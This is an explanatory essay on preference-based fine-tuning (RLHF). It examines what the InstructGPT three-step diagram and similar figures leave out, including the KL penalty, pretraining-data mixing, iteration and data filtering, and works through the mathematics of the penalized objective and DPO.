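# What standard diagrams of preference-based fine-tuning leave out, and how the omissions affect beliefs about it

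## How preference-based fine-tuning works

Preference-based fine-tuning further trains a language model on judgments of which of its outputs is better. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and developers train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

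Explanations of RLHF are often based on a three-step diagram. The best-known version is Figure 2 of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022). This OpenAI paper introduced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of the company's language model GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Standard diagrams of preference-based fine-tuning tend to leave out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ordinary text mixed into training, the repetition of the steps, and the selection of the data. Determining whether these omissions have given researchers, policymakers or the public false beliefs about chatbots requires separate evidence.

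### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a source of probabilities over text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on RLHF, explains, the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and repeating the prediction produces an answer one token at a time. After the words "People went to the", a model might give "moon" a probability of 0.3, "shop" a probability of 0.1, and thousands of other tokens the remainder. A program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

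P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Every stage of training changes these probabilities. The stages differ in the evidence developers use to decide which text should become more likely.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power in the InstructGPT recipe. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust it to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Predicting tokens well requires a good deal of knowledge. *Lecture 10* of a Stanford course (Sharma, 2024) illustrates this with fill-in-the-blank examples, such as naming the Californian city where Stanford University is located, which requires a fact, and completing "I put ___ fork down on the table", which requires grammar.

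A pretrained model has no particular tendency to be helpful. Lecture slides from Linköping University (2024) reproduce an OpenAI example in which the prompt asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This response is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable continuation, since such a request may well appear in a list of others on a web page.

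Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next stage. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the pretrained model to imitate those answers. For the moon-landing prompt, a labeler (a paid annotator) would write a short explanation suited to a child, and training would raise the probability of each token in it. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, some from their labelers and some from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model.

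Writing answers is slow, and people can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. The reward model makes use of this. It takes in text and returns a single number. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a widely used online explainer, says this number should represent human preference.

To train their reward model, Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. Suppose that the SFT model makes four attempts at the moon landing: a clear one, one full of jargon, one about the moon's orbit and one about gravity. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For any pair, the scores r(A) and r(B) imply a probability that a labeler will prefer answer A to answer B:

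P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The Bradley–Terry model, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes as standard, converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other. Equal scores imply a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

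A reward model's score is a prediction of what labelers will prefer, and it can be wrong. The InstructGPT researchers split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the excluded group with 69.6%. The labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so some of the error reflects disagreement among them.

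The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and changes its behavior to earn more. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, the action is a complete answer, and the reward comes from the reward model's score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the usual setup is simpler than classical reinforcement learning because each episode has only one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not determine the next prompt.

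The policy writes an answer to the moon-landing prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes answers that score better than expected more probable and those that score worse less probable. No labeler has to read these answers while the algorithm runs. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts at this stage, without any human labels.

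InstructGPT answered the moon-landing prompt with a sentence about people who went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggests that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

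The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy's score can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving. Researchers call this over-optimization. For instance, if labelers slightly preferred longer answers, a policy could raise its score by padding its answers.

RLHF is one part of post-training, which is all the training a model gets after pretraining. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker, such as a test that code must pass, supplies the reward. Some forms of preference-based fine-tuning skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

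### The three-step diagram

Figure 2 of the InstructGPT paper has three columns, numbered 1 to 3. Each column is a short chain of boxes read from top to bottom.

Column 1 shows supervised fine-tuning. A labeler writes the desired answer to a prompt from a dataset, and the pair is used to fine-tune GPT-3. Column 2 shows how the reward model is trained. A labeler ranks several model outputs for a prompt, shown in boxes A to D, from best to worst, and the ranking is used to train the reward model. In column 3, the policy writes an output for a new prompt, the reward model calculates a reward, and PPO uses the reward to update the policy. Blue arrows mark where data is used to train one of the models.

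The numbering implies that supervised fine-tuning finishes first, then reward model training, then PPO, after which the model is ready. The only loop is in column 3, between the policy and its reward, and no arrow runs from there back to the labelers in column 2.

Other explanations also describe three steps, though not always the same three. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same division as InstructGPT. Hugging Face counts pretraining as the first step. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* counts collecting preference data as the first step and treats supervised fine-tuning as a common preliminary outside the pipeline. "The second step of RLHF" can therefore mean different things in different sources.

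The InstructGPT version has spread widely. OpenAI used a three-step diagram when it announced the models in January 2022 and put another on the page that introduced ChatGPT later that year. The figure also appears well outside machine learning. The review *Application of artificial intelligence chatbots, including ChatGPT, in education, scholarly work, programming* reprints it with its caption. The article *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* describes the three steps in prose, with a prompt about what to do before going to bed.

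### Four parts that diagrams usually leave out

The text of the InstructGPT paper mentions all four of these parts, and each has an everyday counterpart.

The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward. Developers keep a fixed copy of the model, usually the SFT model, as a reference model, and the penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

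The KL penalty always compares the policy with the same starting point. It is easily confused with a feature of PPO that discourages large changes in a single update. That feature compares the policy with its own recent version, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

Pretraining-data mixing adds ordinary next-token training on pretraining text to the reinforcement learning updates. It is meant to keep the policy from losing broader skills while it learns to score well with the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues call PPO with this addition PPO-ptx.

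Developers work in repeated rounds when they collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. The loop in column 3 of the diagram is different because the policy changes many times while the reward model stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls RLHF an ongoing process "rather than a one-time algorithm".

Data filtering means selecting, removing and deduplicating data before training. Developers can filter prompts, answers or comparisons, and they can also filter labelers by hiring only people who pass a test. Polling firms likewise discard duplicate questionnaires and screen their interviewers.

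### When an omission distorts a belief

A diagram has to leave things out to be useful, just as a subway map omits street names and true distances. The caption of the InstructGPT figure refers readers to the methods section for details. Omitting a KL penalty from the figure, for example, is therefore not a flaw in itself, and it does not show that any reader has formed a false belief.

An omission has distorted a belief only if all of the following hold:

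- The belief is false of the real training.
- The belief would be true if the diagram, as drawn, were a complete account of the training.
- The person holds the belief because of the diagram, and not for some other reason.

Reinforcement learning in InstructGPT includes a constraint that holds the model near its starting point, so the reward model's score is not the only thing that shapes its answers. Someone who believes the score alone shapes them is wrong about InstructGPT, but would be right about a procedure that consisted only of the boxes in Figure 2. Whether the belief counts as a distortion depends on where the person got it.

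"The real training" must mean the training of the specific model a belief is about, because recipes vary. If a developer drops the KL penalty, a person who thinks that model was trained without one is right.

Some mistakes about RLHF come from misreading the diagram rather than from what it omits. For example, a reader may think that human labelers score every answer during reinforcement learning, although the diagram shows the reward model doing this. Adding the missing parts would not correct that mistake.

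Causation is the hardest condition to check, because false beliefs about AI training have many possible sources. One is company secrecy. Lambert writes that the most complex recent models have come out without full details of their training. A journalist who thinks a company trained its chatbot in a single pass may have had no better information, regardless of which diagrams were in circulation. The same belief could also come from a loose analogy in a news article or an accurate account of an older model.

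The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that gives some readers the usual diagram and others a fuller one, then compares what they believe. Without such an experiment, one can look for writers who cite or reprint the diagram and then make the specific error it encourages. These cases are weaker evidence, because a writer may have already held the belief and added the diagram later as an illustration.

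## What the published diagrams show and what their papers say

Different diagrams of RLHF leave out different things. A part of the training can appear in the drawing, in the caption, only in the surrounding text, or nowhere in the document. Where it appears matters because people copy figures into slides and articles, sometimes with the caption but usually without the surrounding text.

InstructGPT's Figure 2 and its caption show none of the four parts. But the oldest diagram considered here clearly shows repetition, and some later ones include the KL penalty.

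### InstructGPT's figure and text

The paper covers reinforcement learning in two short paragraphs and a formula. In slightly simplified notation, Ouyang and colleagues train the policy to maximize:

average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( P_policy(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of [ log P_policy(z) ]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. P_policy and P_SFT are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model give to a text, and z is a piece of pretraining text. The numbers β and γ set the strength of the two additions.

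The term with β is the KL penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the SFT model to give an answer. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the answer loses about 0.3 points of reward. An answer that is equally likely under both models loses nothing. InstructGPT's training applies the penalty token by token. The penalty's stated purpose is to reduce over-optimization of the reward model.

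The γ term, which mixes in pretraining data, grows when the policy assigns high probability to ordinary pretraining text. The researchers added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

Column 3 of Figure 2 shows only the score r, which matches the formula with both β and γ set to zero. Neither of the paper's two types of reinforcement learning model was trained that way. The "PPO" models set γ to zero but keep the KL penalty, and the "PPO-ptx" models have both additions. "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx unless the paper specifies otherwise, so the 85% preference over GPT-3 was for a model whose training had two components missing from the figure.

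Someone who reads the paper from the start learns about data mixing before reaching Figure 2. The caption of Figure 1, a chart of results, distinguishes InstructGPT from a variant trained without the "pretraining mix", and the introduction describes mixing among the main findings. The KL penalty first appears in the methods section.

Repetition is harder to classify. Ouyang and colleagues present it as an option, writing that steps 2 and 3 "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons of the current best policy's answers used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons involved answers from supervised models, and some involved answers from PPO models. Labelers therefore judged some answers from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, and no arrow in the figure shows this. But these proportions do not suggest that InstructGPT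 went through many full cycles, so a reader who believes that its training was close to a single pass is not far wrong.

The text also describes two loops that are easier to miss, the first of which involves the prompts. Labelers wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models because customers did not often submit instructions to GPT-3. OpenAI then offered early versions, trained only on demonstrations, in its Playground, a web page for trying out models. Customers' requests to those versions supplied most of the prompts for later training. The prompt "dataset" in Figure 2 therefore came partly from customers' use of the project's earlier models.

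The second loop runs from column 2 back to column 1. The researchers chose their final SFT model by its score from a reward model, although the reward model starts as an SFT model with its last layer removed. The two stages must have overlapped, so the numbers in the figure do not give a strict order of work.

The paper describes data filtering at several points:

- The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt.
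- They kept at most 200 prompts from any one user.
- They filtered personal information out of the training prompts.
- They did not use data from customers who had built the model into live products.
- They told labelers to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

The researchers also selected the labelers, about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI who had done well on a screening test. The test measured how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they identified potentially harmful answers. Figure 2 shows only "a labeler" and omits the selection. In the text, the researchers say that their procedure aligns the model with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves.

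The paper simplifies in its text as well as in its figure. The introduction describes the last step as fine-tuning the model to "maximize this reward", with no mention of a penalty. The three-step summary that opens the methods section has the same gap, and the formula comes several pages later. OpenAI repeated the phrase "maximize this reward" in its public announcement. This makes it harder to blame the diagram for the mistaken belief that the reward model's score alone shaped InstructGPT, because a person could have learned this from OpenAI's prose without seeing the diagram.

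### Earlier diagrams

The first of several predecessors to the InstructGPT figure is a loop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of short video clips. In their Figure 1, the learning algorithm sends actions to an environment and receives observations. Human feedback goes to a "reward predictor", now called a reward model, and the predicted reward goes back to the algorithm. According to the caption, the predictor is trained asynchronously, meaning that its training continues while the agent learns.

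The text describes three processes running at the same time:

1. The agent acts and learns from the predicted reward.
2. A person compares pairs of clips of the agent's behavior.
3. The reward predictor adjusts to fit all comparisons made so far.

A continuous loop was practical because each judgment was quick. The clips lasted one or two seconds, contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and the experiments with human feedback took 30 minutes to five hours of a person's time.

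Christiano and colleagues describe data selection only in the text. They trained several reward predictors and sent people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They also discarded any pair that a person marked as impossible to compare. Their work has no counterpart to the KL penalty or pretraining-data mixing because the agents did not start as pretrained language models.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. Their diagram has two halves, one for training the reward model and one for training the policy. Its labels include "context", "continuation", "human labeler", "reward" and "loss", but there is none for a KL penalty. Repetition appears only in the caption, in one short sentence: "In the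 online case, the processes are interleaved." A copy of the figure without its caption omits this information.

The text gives much more detail than the diagram. The policy's reward is the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, much as in InstructGPT, but the penalty is measured against the language model before reinforcement learning rather than a model trained on demonstrations. Ziegler and colleagues give the penalty three purposes. It encourages variety in the policy's answers, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is reliable. In the style tasks, it also has a stronger role than the word "penalty" suggests. It forms part of the goal, because labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

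They also explain what "interleaved" means in the online version. They trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning began and 19 more times during it. The run covered two million sampled answers, and training paused whenever the labelers fell behind schedule. For the offline version, they collected all the comparisons from the original model, which was much simpler. OpenAI released code only for the offline version. According to Hugging Face, this was the first public code for RLHF on language models, so the earliest working example available to outsiders was also a single pass.

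The three-column layout came a year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with columns for collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy. Sebastian Raschka's article *LLM Training*, in his newsletter Ahead of AI, credits this work with introducing the popular three-step procedure. The method includes a KL penalty and can be repeated, but the researchers collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously. They also filtered their source material to about 123,000 Reddit posts. The abstract of the conference version, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes collecting comparisons, training a reward model and applying reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention the penalty.

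Ouyang and colleagues say they follow these two earlier language-model projects. They combined collecting comparisons and training the reward model into one column and added a column for supervised fine-tuning before it, so their diagram still has three columns.

The diagrams changed from a loop to a row of columns partly because practice changed. In 2017, people gave feedback throughout training. By 2020, they gave it in large batches, which a row of columns describes reasonably well if readers know the steps can be repeated. This change in practice, as well as simplification, may explain why InstructGPT's figure has no return arrow.

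This explanation does not work for the KL penalty. All three language-model projects used one, but none of their process diagrams shows it. The researchers may have thought of it as a detail of the reward calculation rather than a separate step, and a diagram made of steps has no obvious place for a term in a formula.

### Diagrams that include the penalty

Some explainers do include the KL penalty in their diagrams. Hugging Face's guide, published in December 2022, has a diagram of the reinforcement learning stage that shows the policy next to a copy of the initial model. Comparing the two produces the KL penalty, which reduces the reward before PPO updates the policy. The guide explains that without the penalty, the policy can start to write gibberish that still earns a high score.

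Adding the penalty made both models appear to write their own answer to the prompt, according to a note under the diagram. Only the policy writes an answer, and the initial model is used to calculate how likely it would have been to produce that same answer. A reader is also thanked in the guide's acknowledgments for finding a technical error in the KL penalty, which affected both the diagram and the text. Adding detail to a diagram can therefore correct one misunderstanding and introduce another.

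The guide mentions data mixing in its text but wrongly says that the extra pretraining updates in InstructGPT came "from the human annotation set". In Ouyang and colleagues' formula, they come from the pretraining data, which is ordinary text that no labeler wrote for the project. The guide treats repetition as optional and says that most papers had yet to discuss it. Its example is Anthropic's "Iterated Online RLHF", in which successive versions of the policy enter the same ranking system. The guide does not cover data filtering.

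Lambert's teaching materials also show the penalty. The main figure in the reinforcement learning chapter of Lambert's textbook shows a frozen initial model beside the policy. Its caption says that this model calculates probabilities "on the same text", which avoids the misreading that Hugging Face had to warn about. In the 2026 course that accompanies the book, the lecture on regularization (methods for limiting how far training changes a model) opens with a diagram of the whole pipeline, and the caption says that a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. The same lecture covers InstructGPT's data mixing in a bullet point.

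These counterexamples show that leaving out the penalty was a choice and that a readable diagram can include it. But Lambert was also the first author of the Hugging Face guide, so the counterexamples are not independent and are weak evidence about how common such diagrams are.

The table shows where each part appears. "Not used" means that the method does not include the part.

| Diagram | KL penalty | Pretraining-data mixing | Repeated rounds | Data filtering |
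|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Figure 1 | Not used | Not used | Figure, caption and text | Text |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Figure 1 | Text | Not used | Caption and text | Text, as quality control of labeling |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, three-column figure | Text | Not used | Text | Text |
| Ouyang and colleagues, Figure 2 | Text | Text, and the caption of another figure | Text | Text |
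| Hugging Face, reinforcement learning diagram | Figure and text | Text, with an error | Text, as an option | Nowhere |
| Lambert, pipeline diagram in the regularization lecture | Figure, caption and text | Text | Nowhere | Nowhere |

Data filtering is the only part that never appears in a figure or caption. It happens before the steps that the diagrams show, and a box labeled "dataset" doesn't show it. The empty cells for the regularization lecture are weak evidence of an omission, since Lambert covers repeated rounds and filtering elsewhere in the course.

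### How the three steps spread

By the end of 2022, the three steps had become the usual way to explain how chatbots work. On its page introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote a few lines below the three-step diagram that it had run the process several times. Readers who saw the diagram elsewhere would not have seen that text.

Prose explanations followed the same outline. Scale AI (2022), which had recruited some of InstructGPT's labelers, described the three steps and called PPO the "final flourish", but did not mention a KL penalty or data mixing. It did stress the quality of human labels, which the company sells.

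Copies also changed the vocabulary. The original caption calls the third step "reinforcement learning". A Chinese translation of the InstructGPT paper calls the figure a trilogy and labels its third part "RLHF". In the original paper, RLHF also includes training the reward model. The new label makes human feedback seem to belong to the third column, the only one in which no human gives feedback. The translation does keep the pointer to the methods section.

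Raschka's careful redrawing in Ahead of AI adds some parts and leaves out others. He first presents a "canonical" pipeline of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and alignment, then divides RLHF into the three InstructGPT steps and illustrates each one. His explanation of the third step covers only PPO and the reward model's scores. He mentions the KL penalty only in a reading list, in a one-line description of the work by Ziegler and colleagues, and never mentions data mixing.

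The same article covers repetition much better when it compares InstructGPT with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, in a figure annotated with the differences. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and updated them as new errors appeared in the chat model. The chat model went through five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta also filtered data inside the training loop through rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training keeps only the one with the highest score.

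A reader who concludes from the three-step diagram that training was a single pass makes a small error about InstructGPT but is plainly wrong about Llama 2, so Llama 2 is the clearer test of that belief. Raschka reports that people widely considered the InstructGPT procedure to be the method behind ChatGPT too, so readers had some reason to apply the diagram to other models.

The numbers in such summaries can also differ from the paper's. A table comparing recipes in the opening lecture of Lambert's course lists about 100,000 items of preference data and about 100,000 reinforcement learning prompts for InstructGPT. The textbook uses the same round figures, but Lambert adds there that the paper used 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively. The round numbers may describe the typical recipe of the period, but a student who sees only the slide will probably think they are InstructGPT's.

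### From "the standard" to an "early" process

The opening lecture also reprints the InstructGPT figure. Lambert captions it as the picture that became "the standard" approach "for a few years". Later slides take the steps one at a time, and the slide on reinforcement learning adds the KL penalty and its formula. Lambert calls the penalty the main defense against over-optimization. The course therefore reprints the figure without endorsing it as complete, and students see the correction within a few minutes.

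The textbook uses a redrawn version with a caption that begins "A rendition of the early, three stage RLHF process". This wording appears in the introduction, where Lambert uses the three steps to give beginners a first idea of the method, and in the chapter on training recipes. The printed edition from Manning keeps it. The word "early" is a slight correction, since readers can learn from it that the process is old but not what is missing from it.

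The recipes chapter does more. Soon after the three-stage figure, Lambert shows another, captioned as modern post-training "with many rounds", and writes that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many iterative rounds by 2026. The chapter then works through examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, has three stages again, but different ones:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, most of them written by other models.
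2. Preference training on about a million pairs of answers.
3. RLVR, with automatic checks instead of a reward model, on about 10,000 prompts.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was trained in four stages. Its developers first fine-tuned on heavily filtered examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used selected answers from the resulting model to build a new supervised dataset of about 800,000 examples. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning again, on both checkable problems and general preferences. Supervised fine-tuning therefore comes both before and after reinforcement learning, an order that the InstructGPT columns cannot show.

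In the newest recipes in the book, several developers each train a group of specialist models, with separate supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for each specialist, and then use the specialists to teach one final model. The final model writes answers and learns from the probabilities the specialists assign to those answers. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used nine specialists. Lambert notes that such recipes involve fewer successive versions of the model and more parallel branches. A diagram that loops back to the start would fit these recipes less well than it fits Llama 2.

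The KL penalty has a similar history. In the regularization lecture, Lambert reports that it is disappearing from recipes for models that use tools over many steps. The developers of GLM-5, another Chinese model from 2026, removed it to speed up learning, and Kimi K3's recipe has neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert describes most other additions of this kind, including InstructGPT's data mixing, as scaffolding that developers use for one generation of models and remove for the next.

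Adding the four missing parts to Figure 2 would therefore make it a good diagram of InstructGPT, but the added KL penalty would be wrong for Kimi K3.

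## What the KL penalty changes in theory

Figure 2 of the InstructGPT paper shows reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. If training worked that way, the best policy would give the same top-scoring answer to a prompt every time. With the penalty, the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. The distance between these two policies depends on β, which sets the penalty's strength. Some arguments about how RLHF fails apply only to the unpenalized policy, while others apply to both.

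### The two objectives and their solutions

Take a single prompt. Let P(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, P_ref(y) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and r(y) the reward model's score. Without a penalty, the quantity to maximize is the average score:

sum over all answers of P(y) × r(y)

The policy with the highest average score puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or splits it among any that tie, because an average cannot be higher than the highest score in it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of labelers prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the majority's choice slightly higher, so the best policy never gives the other answer.

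With the penalty, the quantity to maximize is:

sum over all answers of P(y) × [ r(y) − β × log( P(y) / P_ref(y) ) ]

The best policy can be found in four steps:

1. Rewrite r(y) as β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), which is the same number. The bracket becomes −β × log( P(y) / [P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] ).
2. The products P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not usually sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide each product by it. This gives a proper set of probabilities, P*(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
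3. Substitute P* into the objective, which becomes β × log Z − β × KL(P, P*).
4. The policy has no effect on β × log Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The objective is therefore highest when P equals P*.

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of the proof, which it notes was already known from work that treats control as statistical inference.

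### A worked example

Suppose the reference model has only three possible answers to the moon-landing prompt. It gives a vague answer with probability 0.70, a clear one with probability 0.29 and a gibberish one with probability 0.01. The reward model scores the vague answer 0, the clear one 1 and, by mistake, the gibberish one 3.

When β is 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1. The products are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, which sum to 1.69. Dividing each product by 1.69 gives the β = 1 row of the table.

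| Policy | Vague answer (reward 0) | Clear answer (reward 1) | Gibberish (reward 3, an error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Best policy, β = 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Best policy, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At β = 1, a policy that always writes gibberish gets a reward of 3 and a KL penalty of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, for a total of −1.6. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives a total of 0.32, and the best policy reaches 0.52.

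Suppose only the clear answer is good. As the penalty weakens, the chance of a good answer rises from 0.29 to 0.47, then falls to 0.31 and finally to zero. This is a small example of over-optimization, which researchers have also measured in real models.

The omission matters more when β is larger. Someone reasoning from the diagram alone would expect the best policy to write gibberish every time. At β = 1, it does so only about one time in eight. That expectation is almost exactly right at β = 0.1, where the best policy writes gibberish all but about one time in ten million.

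β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. With rewards on the scale of this example, such values would make the penalized optimum almost identical to the unpenalized one. The penalty could still matter a great deal in practice, because real training stops well short of either optimum.

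### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that reward maximization is a poor description of the penalized objective. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis fits new evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for P* has the same structure, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the fit to the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior, or updated probabilities.

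Their appendix makes the comparison exact by introducing a yes-or-no event, roughly "this output is optimal", whose probability for a given answer is exp(reward). A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting 3 from every reward in the worked example achieves this without changing the best policy. The event then has a probability of 0.05 for the vague answer, 0.14 for the clear one and 1 for the gibberish. Given that the event happened, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.41 for the vague answer, 0.47 for the clear one and 0.12 for the gibberish, as in the β = 1 row.

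Using this reading, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets a weak penalty as an update on nearly certain evidence and a strong penalty as a modest update.

Korbak and colleagues think this changes more than vocabulary. They point out that an unpenalized policy would collapse onto one answer even if the reward model were perfect, so the collapse is separate from reward errors. They also cite generative distributional control, which moves a model toward a target probability distribution and gets comparable results, though it isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They credit the KL term for RLHF's success because reward maximization without it leads to degenerate text, while a KL-based method works without reward maximization.

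This last step is debatable. Korbak and colleagues themselves show that the penalized objective can also be written as ordinary reward maximization with an adjusted reward, r(y) − β × log(P(y)/P_ref(y)). The adjusted reward is unusual because it changes with the policy, but the mathematics is the same. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β and does not yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments.

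If the reference model is a prior that the reward updates, as in the Bayesian reading, much of its fluency, variety and bias should carry over. This is correct for P* unless β is very small. The diagram instead encourages readers to imagine a pure reward maximizer, which gives them no reason to expect the reference model's habits to last. Both descriptions concern only how often the model gives each answer, not what the network computes internally.

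### How direct preference optimization follows from the formula

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, comes from the same formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β × log( P*(y) / P_ref(y) ) + β × log Z

Z is a problem because computing it requires a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β × log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction about labelers that contains no reward model:

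P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp( β × log(P*(B)/P_ref(B)) − β × log(P*(A)/P_ref(A)) ))

DPO substitutes the policy being trained for P* and adjusts it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. In the worked example with β = 1, the clear answer has 1.61 times its reference probability and the vague answer has 0.59 times its own. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 1, which is the difference in reward. The policy therefore implies the same preference rate as the rewards do, with about 73% of labelers preferring the clear answer.

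The derivation depends on the penalty because, without it, the best policy would show which answer scored highest but not by how much, and nobody could recover the rewards from it. Yet the caption of the opening figure in Rafailov and colleagues' paper describes RLHF as finding a policy that "maximizes the learned reward", without mentioning the penalty. The text includes the penalty a few pages later and describes it as important.

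### Loss of variety

Fine-tuned chatbots often give less varied answers than the models they started from. The three-step diagram suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning maximizes a score and so ends with one answer per prompt.

This is false as a claim about the penalized optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that the best policy gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. But the guarantee is weak because that probability can be extremely small. In the worked example at β = 0.1, the vague answer's probability falls from 0.70 to less than one in a hundred billion.

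Slocum and colleagues calculate how typical settings of the KL penalty affect a policy when labelers disagree. Suppose that 80% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that the reference model gives both equally often. The best policy raises these odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 they become 4^10, or about a million to one, so the policy gives A 99.9999% of the time. At β = 1, it would reproduce the 80/20 split. The conclusion that variety will shrink can therefore hold when the penalty is included, if β is small, but the claim that nothing holds the model back is still wrong.

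Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, even though removing the penalty would make the collapse complete. They object that a single coefficient controls both how strongly the policy is rewarded for spreading its probability widely and how strongly it is rewarded for staying close to the reference model. They propose a separate coefficient for each. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to reward maximization, with the KL term only opposing it. These accounts are compatible because they compare the same objective with different alternatives.

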